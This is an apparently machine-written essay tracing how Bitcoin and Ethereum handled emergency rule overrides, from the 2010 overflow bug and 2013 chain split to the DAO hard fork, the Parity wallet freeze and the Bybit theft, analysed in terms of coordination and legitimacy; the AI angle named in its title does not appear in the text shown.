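# How networks without a central authority decide to override their own rules, and what this shows for governing AI

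## How a network without an owner changes its rules

Bitcoin, Ethereum and similar networks are shared record-keeping systems that no company or government owns. Bitcoin, launched in 2009 by someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, records who holds how many coins. Ethereum, launched in 2015, does the same and also runs programs that hold and move money. Each participant's software applies the protocol rules, the network's built-in criteria for which transactions or records count as valid. Occasionally a theft or software fault forces the people who run the network to decide whether to make an override, meaning a deliberate exception to the protocol rules, or a use of emergency powers, to deal with one particular event.

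The lack of an owner is deliberate. The Cleveland Fed (2019) explains that a trusted party in charge of a payment system can have different goals from its users. It gives the example of paper money, whose holders want it to keep its value, while the government that prints it may prefer to inflate it and collect the revenue. Removing the trusted party avoids this conflict, but it also leaves users with no obvious party to turn to when something breaks.

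### Nodes, miners and validators

A blockchain is a list of transactions grouped into blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its block's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so others can detect the tampering. Nodes are the computers that run the network's software and check every record against the rules. A node discards any block that breaks the rules, no matter who sent it or how much effort went into making it.

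Miners add new blocks to Bitcoin's chain. They race to find a number that, when combined with the block's contents, produces a numerical fingerprint below a set target. They can find it only by trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the computing power. The winner collects newly created coins (50 a block in 2010, 25 in 2013) plus fees. Most miners join pools, which combine their power and split the income, and the pool's operator generally chooses the software that builds the blocks. In 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who pledge coins as security. The network selects validators in proportion to what they have pledged, and those who sign contradictory blocks forfeit some of their pledged coins.

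Two miners can find a block at nearly the same moment. This "happens all the time", according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Bitcoin's software follows the rule that the chain with the most computing work behind it wins, so the side that finds the next block usually prevails. In March 2026, one such tie lasted for two blocks. According to b10c (2026), who runs monitoring nodes, the pool Foundry built blocks 941,881 and 941,882 on its own, while the other pools under observation seemed to follow a rival chain from AntPool and ViaBTC. People did not need to meet to choose between the chains, because both were valid under the same rules.

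A disagreement about the rules themselves has no such tiebreaker, because no participant can force the others to accept a change. Suppose miners with 90% of the computing power began paying themselves double. Nodes on the old software would reject their blocks and wait for blocks from the remaining 10%, and the miners who broke the rule would own coins that no shop or exchange on the old software recognised. Developers can publish a new version but cannot install it on other people's machines. Exchanges, which trade coins for ordinary money, can choose which chain's coins to list as "bitcoin", but they cannot make anyone mine that chain.

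### Soft forks, hard forks and who decides on them

Rule changes come in two kinds, and the difference between them determines much of what happens in an emergency. BitMEX Research's *A Complete History of Bitcoin's Consensus Forks* (2017) defines a soft fork as a change that tightens the rules, so that some previously valid blocks become invalid, and a hard fork as one that loosens them, so that some previously invalid blocks become valid. For example, if miners start enforcing a lower limit on block size, nodes running the old software still accept the smaller blocks. If miners raise the limit, those nodes reject the first block above the old limit, and their owners must upgrade or be left on a separate network.

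A chain split happens when two groups follow different rules and the network divides in two. BitMEX Research counted 19 changes to Bitcoin's rules up to the end of 2017, one of which failed. It found at least three identifiable splits, of about 51 blocks in 2010, 24 in 2013 and six in 2015. The 2015 split resulted from a soft fork. Miners had signalled support for a stricter rule on signatures, but some had not upgraded and were not checking blocks, and they built on an invalid one. A soft fork therefore avoids a split only if most of the mining power actually enforces the new rule.

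Some networks decide on changes through on-chain governance, in which the system itself records and counts votes. These votes are usually stake-weighted, meaning each participant counts in proportion to the coins they hold or have pledged. Other networks use off-chain governance, in which people discuss a change on mailing lists, in chat channels and on calls between developers until objections die down and people install the new version. *Report on Blockchain Governance Dynamics* (De Filippi, Cossar and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven networks and found both methods, used separately and in combination. No single person or body governed any of the eleven, but none of them spread power evenly. Emergency exceptions remained controversial even where a network had procedures or bodies for unforeseen events.

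On-chain votes have the advantage that everyone can see the result, but they may not be representative. In *Limitations of Trust and Legitimacy in Blockchain*, Curry collects figures on organisations that run on top of blockchains and let members vote with tokens. In each of ten popular ones, less than 1% of holders had 90% of the votes, and in nearly half of all such organisations turnout was below 2%. These figures may not carry over to the base networks, although on-chain votes there also follow the rule of one coin, one vote. Off-chain discussion produces no turnout figure, and its result becomes visible only when people run the software or choose not to.

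### Choosing a side

When a network splits, each user has to pick a chain, and a chain's value depends on who else picks it. A coin that no one accepts is useless even if its rules are excellent. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Suppose, for example, that there are two sides, A and B, and each user gains 10 times the share of users on the same side, plus 2 if they prefer that side's rules.

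Consider someone who prefers B and expects a share *s* of users to choose A. Joining A brings them 10*s*. Joining B brings 10(1 − *s*) + 2. The two are equal when 10*s* = 10(1 − *s*) + 2, which gives *s* = 0.6. Once this person expects more than 60% on side A, they join A, although they like B's rules better. By the same reasoning a supporter of A gives up on A when they expect less than 40% there. If half the users prefer each side, the possible outcomes look like this:

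| Outcome | Gain to users who prefer A | Gain to users who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 12 | 10 |
| Everyone on B | 10 | 12 |
| Each user on the preferred side | 7 | 7 |

All three outcomes are stable, meaning that no one gains by changing their choice alone. But the bottom row is worse for everybody than either of the others, including for those who would have "lost". This is a coordination failure, in which people end up with an outcome that nearly all of them like less than another available one because they could not agree or act together.

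Even if 90% of users preferred B, they would all stay on A as long as each expected the rest to stay. The strength of their preference matters more than the number who share it. Replacing the 2 with a larger number *p* raises the tipping point to 0.5 + *p*/20. At *p* = 6, a supporter of B holds out until they expect 80% of users to choose A, and at *p* = 10 or more, no majority can make joining A the better choice. The model treats all users as equal, but a large exchange or mining pool shifts everyone's expectations when it moves.

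### Legitimacy and capture

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls the source of these expectations legitimacy. *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy* (2021) defines it as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", in which people accept an outcome and do their part in bringing it about because each expects everyone else to do the same. The definition is descriptive, so a decision can be legitimate in this sense even if many of the people who carry it out think it is horrible.

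Buterin lists six sources of legitimacy, without pretending that the list is complete:

- Force: people submit to someone who seems strong enough to impose their will, because they expect others to be too frightened to resist.
- Continuity: what was legitimate yesterday is legitimate today unless something intervenes.
- Fairness: the outcome fits an intuitive idea of what is fair.
- Process: the outcome came from a procedure that people already accept, as a law does from a parliament.
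- Performance: the procedure has led to results that satisfy people.
- Participation: people tend to stand by a choice they had a hand in.

Continuity matters most in a network with no owner, I think because of how such a network is built. If nobody acts, the existing rules stay in force, so anyone who wants to override them has to change everyone's expectations at once, while opponents need only do nothing.

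Curry, following the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, separates input legitimacy (who takes part), throughput legitimacy (how the decision is made, and how openly) and output legitimacy (what it achieves, and for whom). These roughly match Buterin's participation, process and performance. Buterin's force and continuity have no obvious place in the scheme, because it is meant for judging whether someone holds power rightfully, whereas Buterin wants to explain why people go along. People may go along with an override that isn't rightful, or the reverse. For example, a handful of engineers who fix a fault overnight score close to zero on input, but everyone may still follow them.

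Capture is control of a shared decision process by a party that uses it for its own ends. A captured process can still follow its own procedure exactly, so legitimacy has to be distinguished from technical control. Buterin gives the example of the Ethereum Name Service, which translates readable names into Ethereum addresses. Seven people held the keys to its central contract, and any four of them could have given themselves the best names. Buterin expects that the community would then have expelled them, set up a new contract with the original owners restored, and switched its applications to the new contract. The prediction is plausible, but it assumes that the community could solve the coordination game of agreeing on a replacement.

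The same test applies to miners, a majority of whom can impose a soft fork that blocks certain transactions. Such a fork looks technically the same whether users wanted it or the miners are attacking them, and in Buterin's view the only difference is legitimacy.

### August 2010: 184 billion coins too many

Bitcoin's rules are supposed to cap the supply at 21 million coins. On 15 August 2010, at 17:05 UTC, block 74,638 included a transaction that spent half a coin and paid out 92.2 billion coins to each of two addresses. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* gives the total as 184,467,440,737 coins. The sum was too large for the software to store, so it wrapped round to a negative number. The software checked that the transaction paid out no more than it took in, so the negative total passed.

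According to Bitcoin Institute's *The day 184 billion BTC was minted*, the developer Jeff Garzik posted the first public warning at 18:08, and Nakamoto announced a repaired version, 0.3.10, at 23:48. The forum thread *overflow bug SERIOUS* (2010) records much of what happened in between. Gavin Andresen, another developer, offered a stopgap patch after "a very small amount of testing". Nakamoto posted a fuller patch and asked people to stop mining, since each new block on the bad chain was another that the good chain had to overtake. One user thought the community was already "too big and distributed" for quick voluntary action.

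The patch was a soft fork that rejected any transaction paying out more than 21 million coins. Upgraded nodes therefore refused block 74,638 and built a new chain from block 74,637. The new chain was also valid under the old rules, so older nodes switched to it automatically, without their operators installing the patch, once it had more proof of work than the old one. This happened around block 74,691, at about 09:00 UTC the next morning.

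The losses were small and fell on few people. Ordinary payments from the abandoned chain moved to the new one and had to be confirmed again. Miners lost 50 coins for each block they had found on the abandoned chain, or about 2,550 coins over 51 blocks. Nakamoto pointed out in the thread that those coins had not yet matured, so their owners could not have spent them. Only the person who made the transaction had a great deal to lose, and that person never came forward. No one in the thread argued for keeping the coins the transaction had created. The code had accepted them, but every user had joined on the understanding that such coins could not exist, and leaving them in place would have made everybody's holdings worthless.

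### March 2013: the majority goes back

The second repair was harder, because the software on both sides was working more or less as its users expected. In February 2013 the developers released version 0.8, which used a new database. The old database could hold only about 10,000 locks on its entries at once, and nobody had realised that this limit acted as a rule about which blocks were valid. On 11 March a miner produced block 225,430, which touched so many transactions that it exceeded the limit. Nodes on 0.8 accepted the block, but many on 0.7 and earlier could not process it and carried on without it. The official post-mortem, *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013), estimates that around 60% of the mining power was on the 0.8 side.

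Arvind Narayanan's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* (2015) reconstructs the night from the developers' public chat log. Just after midnight UTC, the developers realized that the network had split. At 00:18 one of them, Pieter Wuille, e-mailed the development list with the natural remedy, which was for everyone to upgrade. Minutes later another developer, Luke Dashjr, pointed out in the chat that all versions could accept the old chain, but only 0.8 could accept the new one. If most miners went back to 0.7, the old chain would overtake the new one and every node would follow it automatically. If they stayed on 0.8, the split would last until the last user of the old software had upgraded.

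Andresen, by then lead developer, resisted at first, saying "first rule of bitcoin: majority hashpower wins". Wuille had changed his mind and argued that even with 90% of mining power on 0.8, merchants on old software would be exposed to fraud. At 00:43 the operator of BTC Guild, a pool with between 20% and 30% of all mining power, offered to move the majority back to the old software on his own and asked for confirmation. Wuille wanted consensus first. Two minutes later Garzik and Andresen had both agreed. At 01:01 Wuille reversed the earlier advice in *Warning* (2013), explaining that the old chain was "the only chain every client out there will accept". A few developers also used a key they held to broadcast an alert to every node.

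The effect of the switch took some hours to show. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013), the 0.8 chain's lead grew to 13 blocks before the old chain began to catch up at about 03:30, and the two drew level at block 225,454, at 06:19. Miners on the abandoned chain lost the rewards for 24 blocks, 600 coins worth about $26,000 at the time. BTC Guild and a second pool, Slush, had given up their own earnings by returning to the old chain. Someone also spent about $10,000 worth of coins twice, once on each chain, at the expense of the payment company OKPay, and said they had only wanted to see whether it could be done. The price of Bitcoin fell by about a quarter but soon recovered most of the loss.

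BTC Guild's sacrifice may have been less selfless than it seems. Narayanan observes that if the pool's operator expected the old chain to win anyway, any further work on the new chain would be wasted, and the pool would lose least by leaving at once. The pool was also big enough to make the old chain win. With 60% to 67% of the mining power on 0.8, moving 20 to 30 percentage points to the old chain raised its share to between 53% and 70%. Thousands of small miners in the same position would each have had reason to wait for the others, while more users saw the warning in their software and upgraded, which made the plan steadily harder to carry out.

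Bitcoin Magazine argued that the rush was unnecessary, since if the developers had done nothing, users of 0.7 would only have had to upgrade. Narayanan, who attributes the remark to Buterin, disagrees. Many miners left their machines unattended, so the split would have lasted days, with more time for fraud. Some miners might even have stayed on the old chain on purpose, since a miner earns a larger share of the blocks where there is less competition. No one can know how the alternative would have turned out, but the downgrade was clearly the smaller risk. It also only postponed the change. In substance, the developers later went ahead with the hard fork they had refused in March, but this time they gave users notice. They released version 0.8.1, which enforced the old limit for two months, and urged everyone to upgrade or adjust their settings. After the limit lapsed on 15 May, the network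 took until 16 August to accept a block that unpatched nodes could not follow, and BitMEX Research reports no evidence of trouble.

In both years a very small group could act fast. In 2010 it was Nakamoto and two or three helpers, and people installed the releases because they came from Nakamoto. In 2013 it was a few developers in one chat channel who could reach the pool operators directly, when a few pools and large miners held over 70% of the mining power. Hardly anybody outside these groups had a say, and few objected. Narayanan's explanation is that the split had a correct technical answer, the developers had a settled way of finding it, and users trusted their competence. The dispute over block size that was under way when Narayanan wrote had none of these advantages, because the parties wanted different things. It may also have helped that neither the 2010 nor the 2013 repair took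 coins from anyone with a recognised claim to them, apart from some hours of mining income.

The episode left some people uneasy. Bitcoin Magazine asked whether, if a few people could do this, they could also reverse a million-dollar theft or raise the limit of 21 million coins. It answered that pool operators have power only while miners stay with them, and individual miners can move to another pool almost instantly. In 2011, many had left the pool Deepbit whenever it passed half of the network's total mining power. The threat of leaving is a check on a pool that breaks rules its miners care about, but its effect is less clear when the miners themselves disagree about whether a theft should stand, as they did on Ethereum in 2016 after the theft from an investment fund called The DAO.

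## Ethereum: the reversal of 2016 and the refusals that followed

The DAO was an investment fund that existed only as a program on Ethereum. The name stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", the general term for a group that keeps its rules and money in such programs. Investors sent the fund ether, Ethereum's coin, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. Slock.it, the small company that wrote the code, hoped its internet-connected locks would be the first project financed.

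The sale ran from 30 April 2016 until late May. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* says it raised about 11.5 million ether, while DuPont, in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, gives nearly 12 million. Either amount was about 14% of all ether then in existence. Most accounts value it at around $150 million. DuPont's figure of $250 million is probably the value of the same ether at the higher price it had reached by mid-June.

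Investors had some warning. DuPont recounts that on 26 May the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer published a list of eight possible weaknesses and asked for a moratorium. Slock.it replied that it would deal with them and that nobody needed to panic. The eight weaknesses concerned incentives rather than faulty code, but in early June programmers also found a coding error, which they called "race to empty".

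On 17 June an unknown attacker exploited an error of this kind. A member who disagreed with the majority could "split" from The DAO and take their share into a new fund, called a child DAO. The program sent out the ether before it updated its records, so the attacker could request the split again while the first one was still running and collect the same share many times. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund, into a child DAO this way.

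The attacker could not spend the ether yet, because the rules for child DAOs imposed a waiting period. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016), posted the same day, Buterin told users that the ether would stay where it was for about another 27 days.

### The soft fork that failed

*Will ETH Survive?* (Shin, 2022) reconstructs the first hours from messages between developers and exchange operators. A member of Ethereum's communications team asked all exchanges to stop trading ether. Mark called for a hard fork and a "rollback", a return to an earlier state of the ledger, and cited Bitcoin's repair of 2013 as a precedent. The exchange operators were appalled. The comparison with Bitcoin was weak, because in June 2016 Ethereum's network had not split and every node agreed on what the ledger recorded.

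In his statement, Buterin ruled out a rollback and instead proposed a soft fork, under which miners would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would trap the attacker's ether while people discussed what to do with it. Meanwhile, a group of developers and security experts calling themselves the Robin Hood Group used the attacker's method to move most of the remaining ether into child DAOs they controlled. By BitMEX's count, they secured about 70% of the fund, though the attacker could still follow them into a child DAO and use the same method again.

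Miners voted on the soft fork through the gas limit. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum measures and charges for computation, and miners can move the limit per block slightly up or down. According to *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), miners in favour started version 1.4.8 of Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, with an option that pushed the limit down from 4.7 million. The soft fork would take effect if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. Anyone who did not update counted as voting against. Szilágyi stressed that the release was meant to buy time and did not commit anyone to a hard fork.

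Two days before the soft fork was expected to activate, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog run by computer scientists, showed how it could be used to cripple the network. Normally the sender of a program pays for the computation it uses, even if it fails. Under the soft fork, miners would have to run a program to find out whether it touched the attacker's ether, and discard it without collecting a fee if it did. Anyone could therefore send programs that performed a million demanding calculations and touched that ether in the last line. Miners could not reliably screen out such programs by reading the code, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it.

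Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the flaw for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development, and pointed out that nobody could withdraw the ether before 14 July. Miners reversed their votes within hours. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) concluded more broadly that even a majority of Ethereum's miners could not block transactions based on what those transactions do when run. The soft fork had been the cautious option, and without it the community had to choose between a hard fork and leaving the attacker with the ether.

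### What the hard fork changed

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan on 15 July. Developers had drawn up a list of accounts that included The DAO, its reserve account and the child DAOs. At the start of block 1,920,000, the software would move all the ether in these accounts to a new contract (a program on Ethereum), from which token holders could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens.

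When the block arrived on 20 July, about 12 million ether moved. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) calls this an "irregular state change". (An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a numbered document describing a change to the network.) An account's balance normally falls only when its owner signs a payment or its program makes one. Here the balances changed because the new software contained an instruction to change them. The general rules stayed the same, and the exception applied once, to the accounts on the list. Old software, which calculated balances the ordinary way, got a different result and rejected the block.

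The fork erased no blocks, though people often call it a rollback. The record of the theft is still in the chain, and payments that other people made between 17 June and 20 July were unaffected. Such a narrow correction was possible only because the stolen ether was still in the child DAO. The 27 days had run out on 14 July, but the attacker still had to get through another voting period before withdrawing the ether. On the chain that rejected the fork, the attacker first moved the coins on 6 September.

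### How the default settings worked

Geth contained both sets of rules, and its developers had to decide which would be the default. Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. Ether holders would settle it by voting on a website called Carbonvote. The site would tally the votes at block 1,894,000, which came on 16 July, about four days before the fork. Anyone who had not yet voted had roughly a day to do so after learning that the vote would set the default.

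The result made the fork the default, so a user who installed the latest version and changed no settings joined it. In the soft-fork vote, a miner who did nothing had counted as a no. Users who wanted the old chain were supposed to install the new version too and start it with the option "oppose-dao-fork", as Buterin explained in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). Users who never updated stayed on the old chain, whether they meant to or not.

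Nobody had to accept the default, but everyone could infer from it what most others would probably do, and in a coordination game this can be decisive. The mining pool Ethpool polled its members, and 65% of the computing power that voted was against the fork. (One member said a customer had rented mining machines at a premium that day, apparently to swing the poll towards no.) Ethpool joined the fork anyway, because the other large pools were joining and it did not want its miners to earn coins on a chain that might soon be worthless. Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain after the fork, but some of them had joined because they expected the others to.

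### The coin vote

Ether holders voted on Carbonvote by sending an empty transaction to a "yes" or a "no" address, and the site counted the ether held at the sender's address. The final tally was about 4.5 million ether, 87% of it in favour of the fork. This was about 5.5% of the roughly 82 million ether that existed at the time.

Other sources give different figures. Buterin (2017), in *Notes on Blockchain Governance*, puts participation at 4.5%, and may have confused it with the 4.5 million ether. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87% of ether holders had voted for the fork, and Osterrieder (2025), in lecture slides, writes that 5.5% of all holders voted. Both describe shares of ether as shares of holders, but Carbonvote counted coins, and it is unknown how many people held them.

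The vote provided a weak mandate. The yes side led by about 3.3 million ether, or about 4% of the supply. The attacker's child DAO held more than that, and would have reversed the result if its ether could have voted. Buterin argues in his essay that low turnout weakens a vote's legitimacy and lets someone with a small percentage of the coins swing it. Carbonvote ignored votes from known exchange addresses, which prevented exchanges from voting with their customers' coins but also shut out customers who kept their ether there. People who stood to get money back had the strongest reason to vote, and Carbonvote did not count them separately.

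In the vote's defence, it changed no rules by itself. Buterin calls this kind of vote loosely coupled, because people must still download and run the software before the change takes effect, and they can ignore a result they think is rigged. The vote set a default, which users then accepted or refused. Later evidence is consistent with the tally. About 85% of miners followed the fork, and Fortune (2016) reported that by September 2016 the coins on the old chain were worth $119 million in total, compared with about $1 billion for the ether on the new one. These measures are not independent, since miners and buyers had seen the vote, but there is little sign of a hidden majority against the fork. The vote is better evidence that people would tolerate the fork than that they had authorised it.

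### Who held DAO tokens

No one published a list of the decision-makers who had money in The DAO. BitMEX counts 22,873 accounts holding tokens. Fortune reported opponents' complaint that influential investors in the fund were lobbying for the fork. *Vitalik The Hedge Fund Manager*, a hostile BitMEX blog post, states that Buterin bought DAO tokens while they were trading at a discount, but BitMEX admits it does not know how many he bought or whether he bought more after the theft.

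Other ties are easier to document. The DAO had "curators", well-known figures who were meant to handle disputes and emergencies and whose names helped sell it. BitMEX lists eleven of them, including Buterin, Zamfir, the Foundation's Alex Van de Sande, and Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum who resigned as curator before the attack. Van de Sande also belonged to the Robin Hood Group. Charles Hoskinson, a former chief executive of Ethereum, told CoinDesk (*Ex-Ethereum CEO*, 2016) that the Foundation should have stayed out of the matter because of "a clear conflict of interest".

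The charge is partly fair. The fund held 14% of all ether, so it would have been hard to find prominent people in Ethereum with no stake in it. Many of them presumably had far more money in ether than in DAO tokens, and they may have supported the fork because they thought it best for ether. But outsiders could not check this, and the developers could easily have declared their holdings.

### The case for the fork and the case against it

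Supporters argued that this was a theft, because no investor had meant to let anyone collect the same share many times. They also argued that the ether could go back to its owners with hardly any collateral damage, because it had not reached any innocent third party. By November 2017, token holders had withdrawn 97.3% of the refundable ether.

The amount at stake strengthened the case for a fork. The attacker had more than 4% of all ether, and Ethereum's developers already planned to switch to validators, who would pledge coins to take part in running the network. Letting the theft stand might therefore have given the thief a lasting say in how the network ran. Ethereum was also less than a year old, and many of its early enthusiasts had lost money in the theft. Hacking Distributed estimated that they would lose between 30% and 100% of their investment without a fork. Mark thought that the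 price of ether would fall to 50 cents and never recover.

Opponents replied that Ethereum had worked exactly as it should. They said the fault was in a program one company had written to run on it, which people had invested in without checking. One participant in Shin's account described the matter as "a crappy smart contract and careless investors". Tristan D'Agosta of the exchange Poloniex thought an unreliable ledger would frighten the market more than the theft would.

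Many of them summed up their objection as "code is law". The phrase comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it to observe that software constrains people much as laws do. In the dispute over The DAO, it became the principle that whatever the program permits is allowed. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) spell out the implication that if software can be exploited, exploiting it breaks no law. The DAO's promoters had advertised the fund on this basis, so its investors were in a poor position to ask for an exception.

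Taken literally, the principle is too broad, because it would also have protected the 184 billion coins that a Bitcoin user created in 2010. Opponents of the DAO fork reply, with good reason, that the 2010 repair kept a promise made to every Bitcoin user, whereas Ethereum had broken no promise in 2016 and the fork made an exception for the customers of one fund. Supporters could answer only that the users, who choose which software to run, may make such an exception if they want to. This correctly describes the users' power but gives no guidance on when to use it. Legal scholars have since compared the episode to a "state of exception".

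The opponents' most practical worry was that if developers and miners moved one person's coins, governments would see that they could and ask them to move other people's. Opponents could make this argument without any sympathy for the attacker. Philip Potter of the exchange Bitfinex warned in the first hours that the consequences would be "far reaching".

### Ethereum Classic

Some opponents kept the old chain running under the name Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". About 15% of miners had not followed the fork, which was enough to keep adding blocks. On 23 July, three days after the split, Poloniex began trading the old chain's coin as ETC, and other exchanges followed. ETC's price at one point reached a third of ether's.

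Everyone who held ether before block 1,920,000 had the same number of coins on both chains after the split, so they could wait and see or sell whichever they liked less. Only miners had to choose between the chains, and a listed price gave them a reason to mine the smaller one. Krawisz argued at the time, in *Who Controls Ethereum?*, that investors rather than developers decide which chain wins, and hoped that they would abandon the fork. The argument has held up better than that hope. The forked chain kept the Ethereum name, most of the developers and the Foundation's backing, and Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts Classic at far less than 1% of Ethereum's market value.

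The split exposed people on both sides to losses. The two chains used the same transaction format, so anyone could copy a payment from one chain and repeat it on the other. A person who meant to spend only ether could lose the matching ETC as well. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin advised users to separate their coins with a special contract, and to test it first with a very small amount.

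The DAO's money caused a second quarrel on the old chain, where the child DAOs still existed and the rescuers controlled about 8.1 million ETC. In August, they and the Swiss exchange Bity tried to convert much of this into other currencies without announcing it. Poloniex froze 2.3 million of the ETC, and two days later the group announced that it would distribute ETC to the token holders instead. Investors who claimed on both chains therefore got all their ether back, plus about 70% of the ETC.

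On Classic the attacker kept the proceeds. In September 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ETC out of the child DAO and donated 1,000 ETC to a fund for Classic's developers. BitMEX estimated that nearly 3.4 million of the coins were still untouched at the end of 2017 and were worth $58 million, more than everything stolen had been worth on the day of the theft.

Classic had split off so that nobody could alter its ledger, but its small size later made the ledger relatively easy to alter. Renting enough machines to outpace the honest miners is cheap on a small chain. Attackers rewrote Classic's recent history in January 2019 and three times in August 2020, and spent the same coins twice at the expense of exchanges.

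### The Parity freeze

The next large request came from people close to the centre of Ethereum. Parity Technologies, a company co-founded by Wood, offered a wallet that required several people to approve each payment. To save costs, all these wallets relied on one shared program, which the company had published without setting an owner. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 became its owner and triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. Every wallet that relied on the program stopped working. Parity counted 587, holding 513,774 ether worth about $150 million at the time. More than half of the ether belonged to the foundation behind Polkadot, another of Wood's projects.

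Nobody had stolen this ether and nobody could spend it, so a repair would have taken nothing from anyone. In this respect, the case for an exception was stronger than in 2016.

The first formal attempt, EIP-867, covered more than the Parity case. Dan Phifer, James Levy and Reuben Youngblom submitted it in early 2018 to propose a standard form for requests to recover lost ether. Each request would include a machine-readable list of the balances or programs to correct, so that developers of Ethereum software could apply the corrections in the same way every time. The proposal did not itself return any money. Critics saw it as a permanent process for bailouts, while supporters replied that people would ask for exceptions anyway and that a known procedure was fairer than favours for the well connected.

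Yoichi Hirai was one of the editors who checked such proposals before publication, a job that covered their form and not their merits. He refused to let this one through, and in February 2018 he resigned. He was worried that helping to alter other people's balances might count as tampering with electronic records under Japanese criminal law. A network without an owner still depends on identifiable people, who may refuse to help with an override if they fear it is a crime.

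In April Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, submitted EIP-999, which dealt only with the frozen wallets. It would have made them usable again by replacing the destroyed program with a corrected copy, without moving any ether or reversing any transactions. In a week-long coin vote, about 55% of the ether voted was against and 39% in favour, and the rest was indifferent. Again only a small part of the supply took part, and the doubts about the 2016 mandate apply equally to this result. Developers could not agree to go ahead, Parity said it did not intend to split the network over the matter, and the ether stayed locked.

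### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about 400,000 ether from the exchange Bybit, along with tokens representing about 110,000 more in pledged ether, worth close to $1.5 billion in total. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had tampered with the web page Bybit's staff used to approve payments. The staff saw a routine transfer but signed a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

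Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin to consider rolling the chain back. He argued that the community had already voted against an unchangeable ledger in 2016 and might as well do so again. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, suggested that a rollback might need a vote.

Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developer calls at the Ethereum Foundation, gave the fullest reply. He argued that no protocol rule had failed, because Bybit's staff had signed a payment that was valid under those rules. The thieves had also been free to move the ether at once, whereas the DAO attacker had faced a waiting period. And Ethereum was now connected to so many other systems that the side effects of any intervention would be almost unmanageable.

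These reasons apply differently to the two things that people meant by "rollback". One was to return the whole chain to its state before the theft. This would have cancelled every later transaction, more than a million for each day that had passed. Many of these were tied to a payment or transfer outside Ethereum, in a bank account or on another blockchain, which no change to Ethereum could undo. Someone who had sold ether for dollars after the theft would have got the ether back and kept the dollars. Since 2022 the software has also treated blocks as final after about 13 minutes, so operators would have had to override that rule by hand.

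The other meaning was an irregular state change like the one in 2016. To make one, developers need a list of accounts that will still hold the stolen coins when the new software takes effect. In 2016 they had 33 days between the theft and the fork. Bybit's thieves spread the ether over dozens of addresses within hours and converted most of it to bitcoin within two weeks, much of it through the exchange network THORChain. Any published list would have been out of date before people could install the software, and a growing share of the coins would have belonged to buyers who had nothing to do with the theft.

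### Why the community acted only once

| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity, 2017 | Bybit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether lost or locked | 3.6 million | 514,000 | about 510,000 |
| Share of all ether | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Value at the time | about $50 million | about $150 million | about $1.5 billion |
| Who lost | 22,873 accounts | 587 wallets | one exchange, which covered the loss |
| Was a narrow correction feasible? | yes, for several weeks | yes, indefinitely | no, after the first hours |

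The size of the loss fits the community's decisions well when measured as a share of all ether, but not in dollars, since the community reversed the smallest of the three dollar losses. A contested fork puts everyone's coins at risk for the benefit of a few. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a split that costs all holders 10% of the value of their coins. The expected cost is then 1% of the value of all ether, well below the 4.4% that the attacker had taken in 2016 and twice the 0.5% locked in the Parity wallets. The chance of a split and the 10% loss are invented, but the comparison would come out the same way over a fairly wide range of values.

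The number of victims also fits the outcomes, and probably affected them through the vote. The DAO's investors had held 14% of all ether, so many of the people deciding on the refund would receive it. In 2018 nearly everyone who voted was deciding whether to rescue somebody else. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of victims from that of the relative size of the loss, because both fit the outcomes. Carbonvote's figures also don't show how DAO investors voted.

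Technical feasibility explains the refusal in 2025 but not the one in 2018. EIP-999, the 2018 proposal, was simpler than the DAO fork and had no deadline, though the lack of a deadline may have hurt its chances. In July 2016 people knew that the attacker would get away with the ether if they waited. In 2018 they could put off the decision without harm to themselves, and the existing rules stayed in force while they waited.

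The 2016 precedent worked against later claimants. Supporters of that fork could present it as a single exception for a young network. A second would have undermined that claim and raised the question of why other victims had received nothing, including those who lost about 150,000 ether to thieves in July 2017 through an earlier fault in Parity's wallets. By then everyone had also seen a fork split the network. EIP-867 weakened the case of Parity's users by turning a request for one repair into a debate about all future repairs. Hayes's appeal to precedent in 2025 persuaded hardly any developers.

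Entanglement with other systems was a minor consideration in 2018 and close to decisive by 2025. It makes intervention harder and changes who would settle a split. In 2016, ether holders and miners could decide the matter more or less among themselves. Now much of the money on Ethereum consists of tokens that companies promise to redeem for dollars. After a split, a company can honour its tokens on only one of the two chains, so they would be worth a dollar only on the chain it picked. In August 2022, when some miners planned to keep a version of Ethereum going after the switch to validators, Circle and Tether, the issuers of the two largest dollar tokens, announced that they would support only the chain with validators.

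## Bitcoin: the block size dispute of 2015–2017 and the failed fork of 2026

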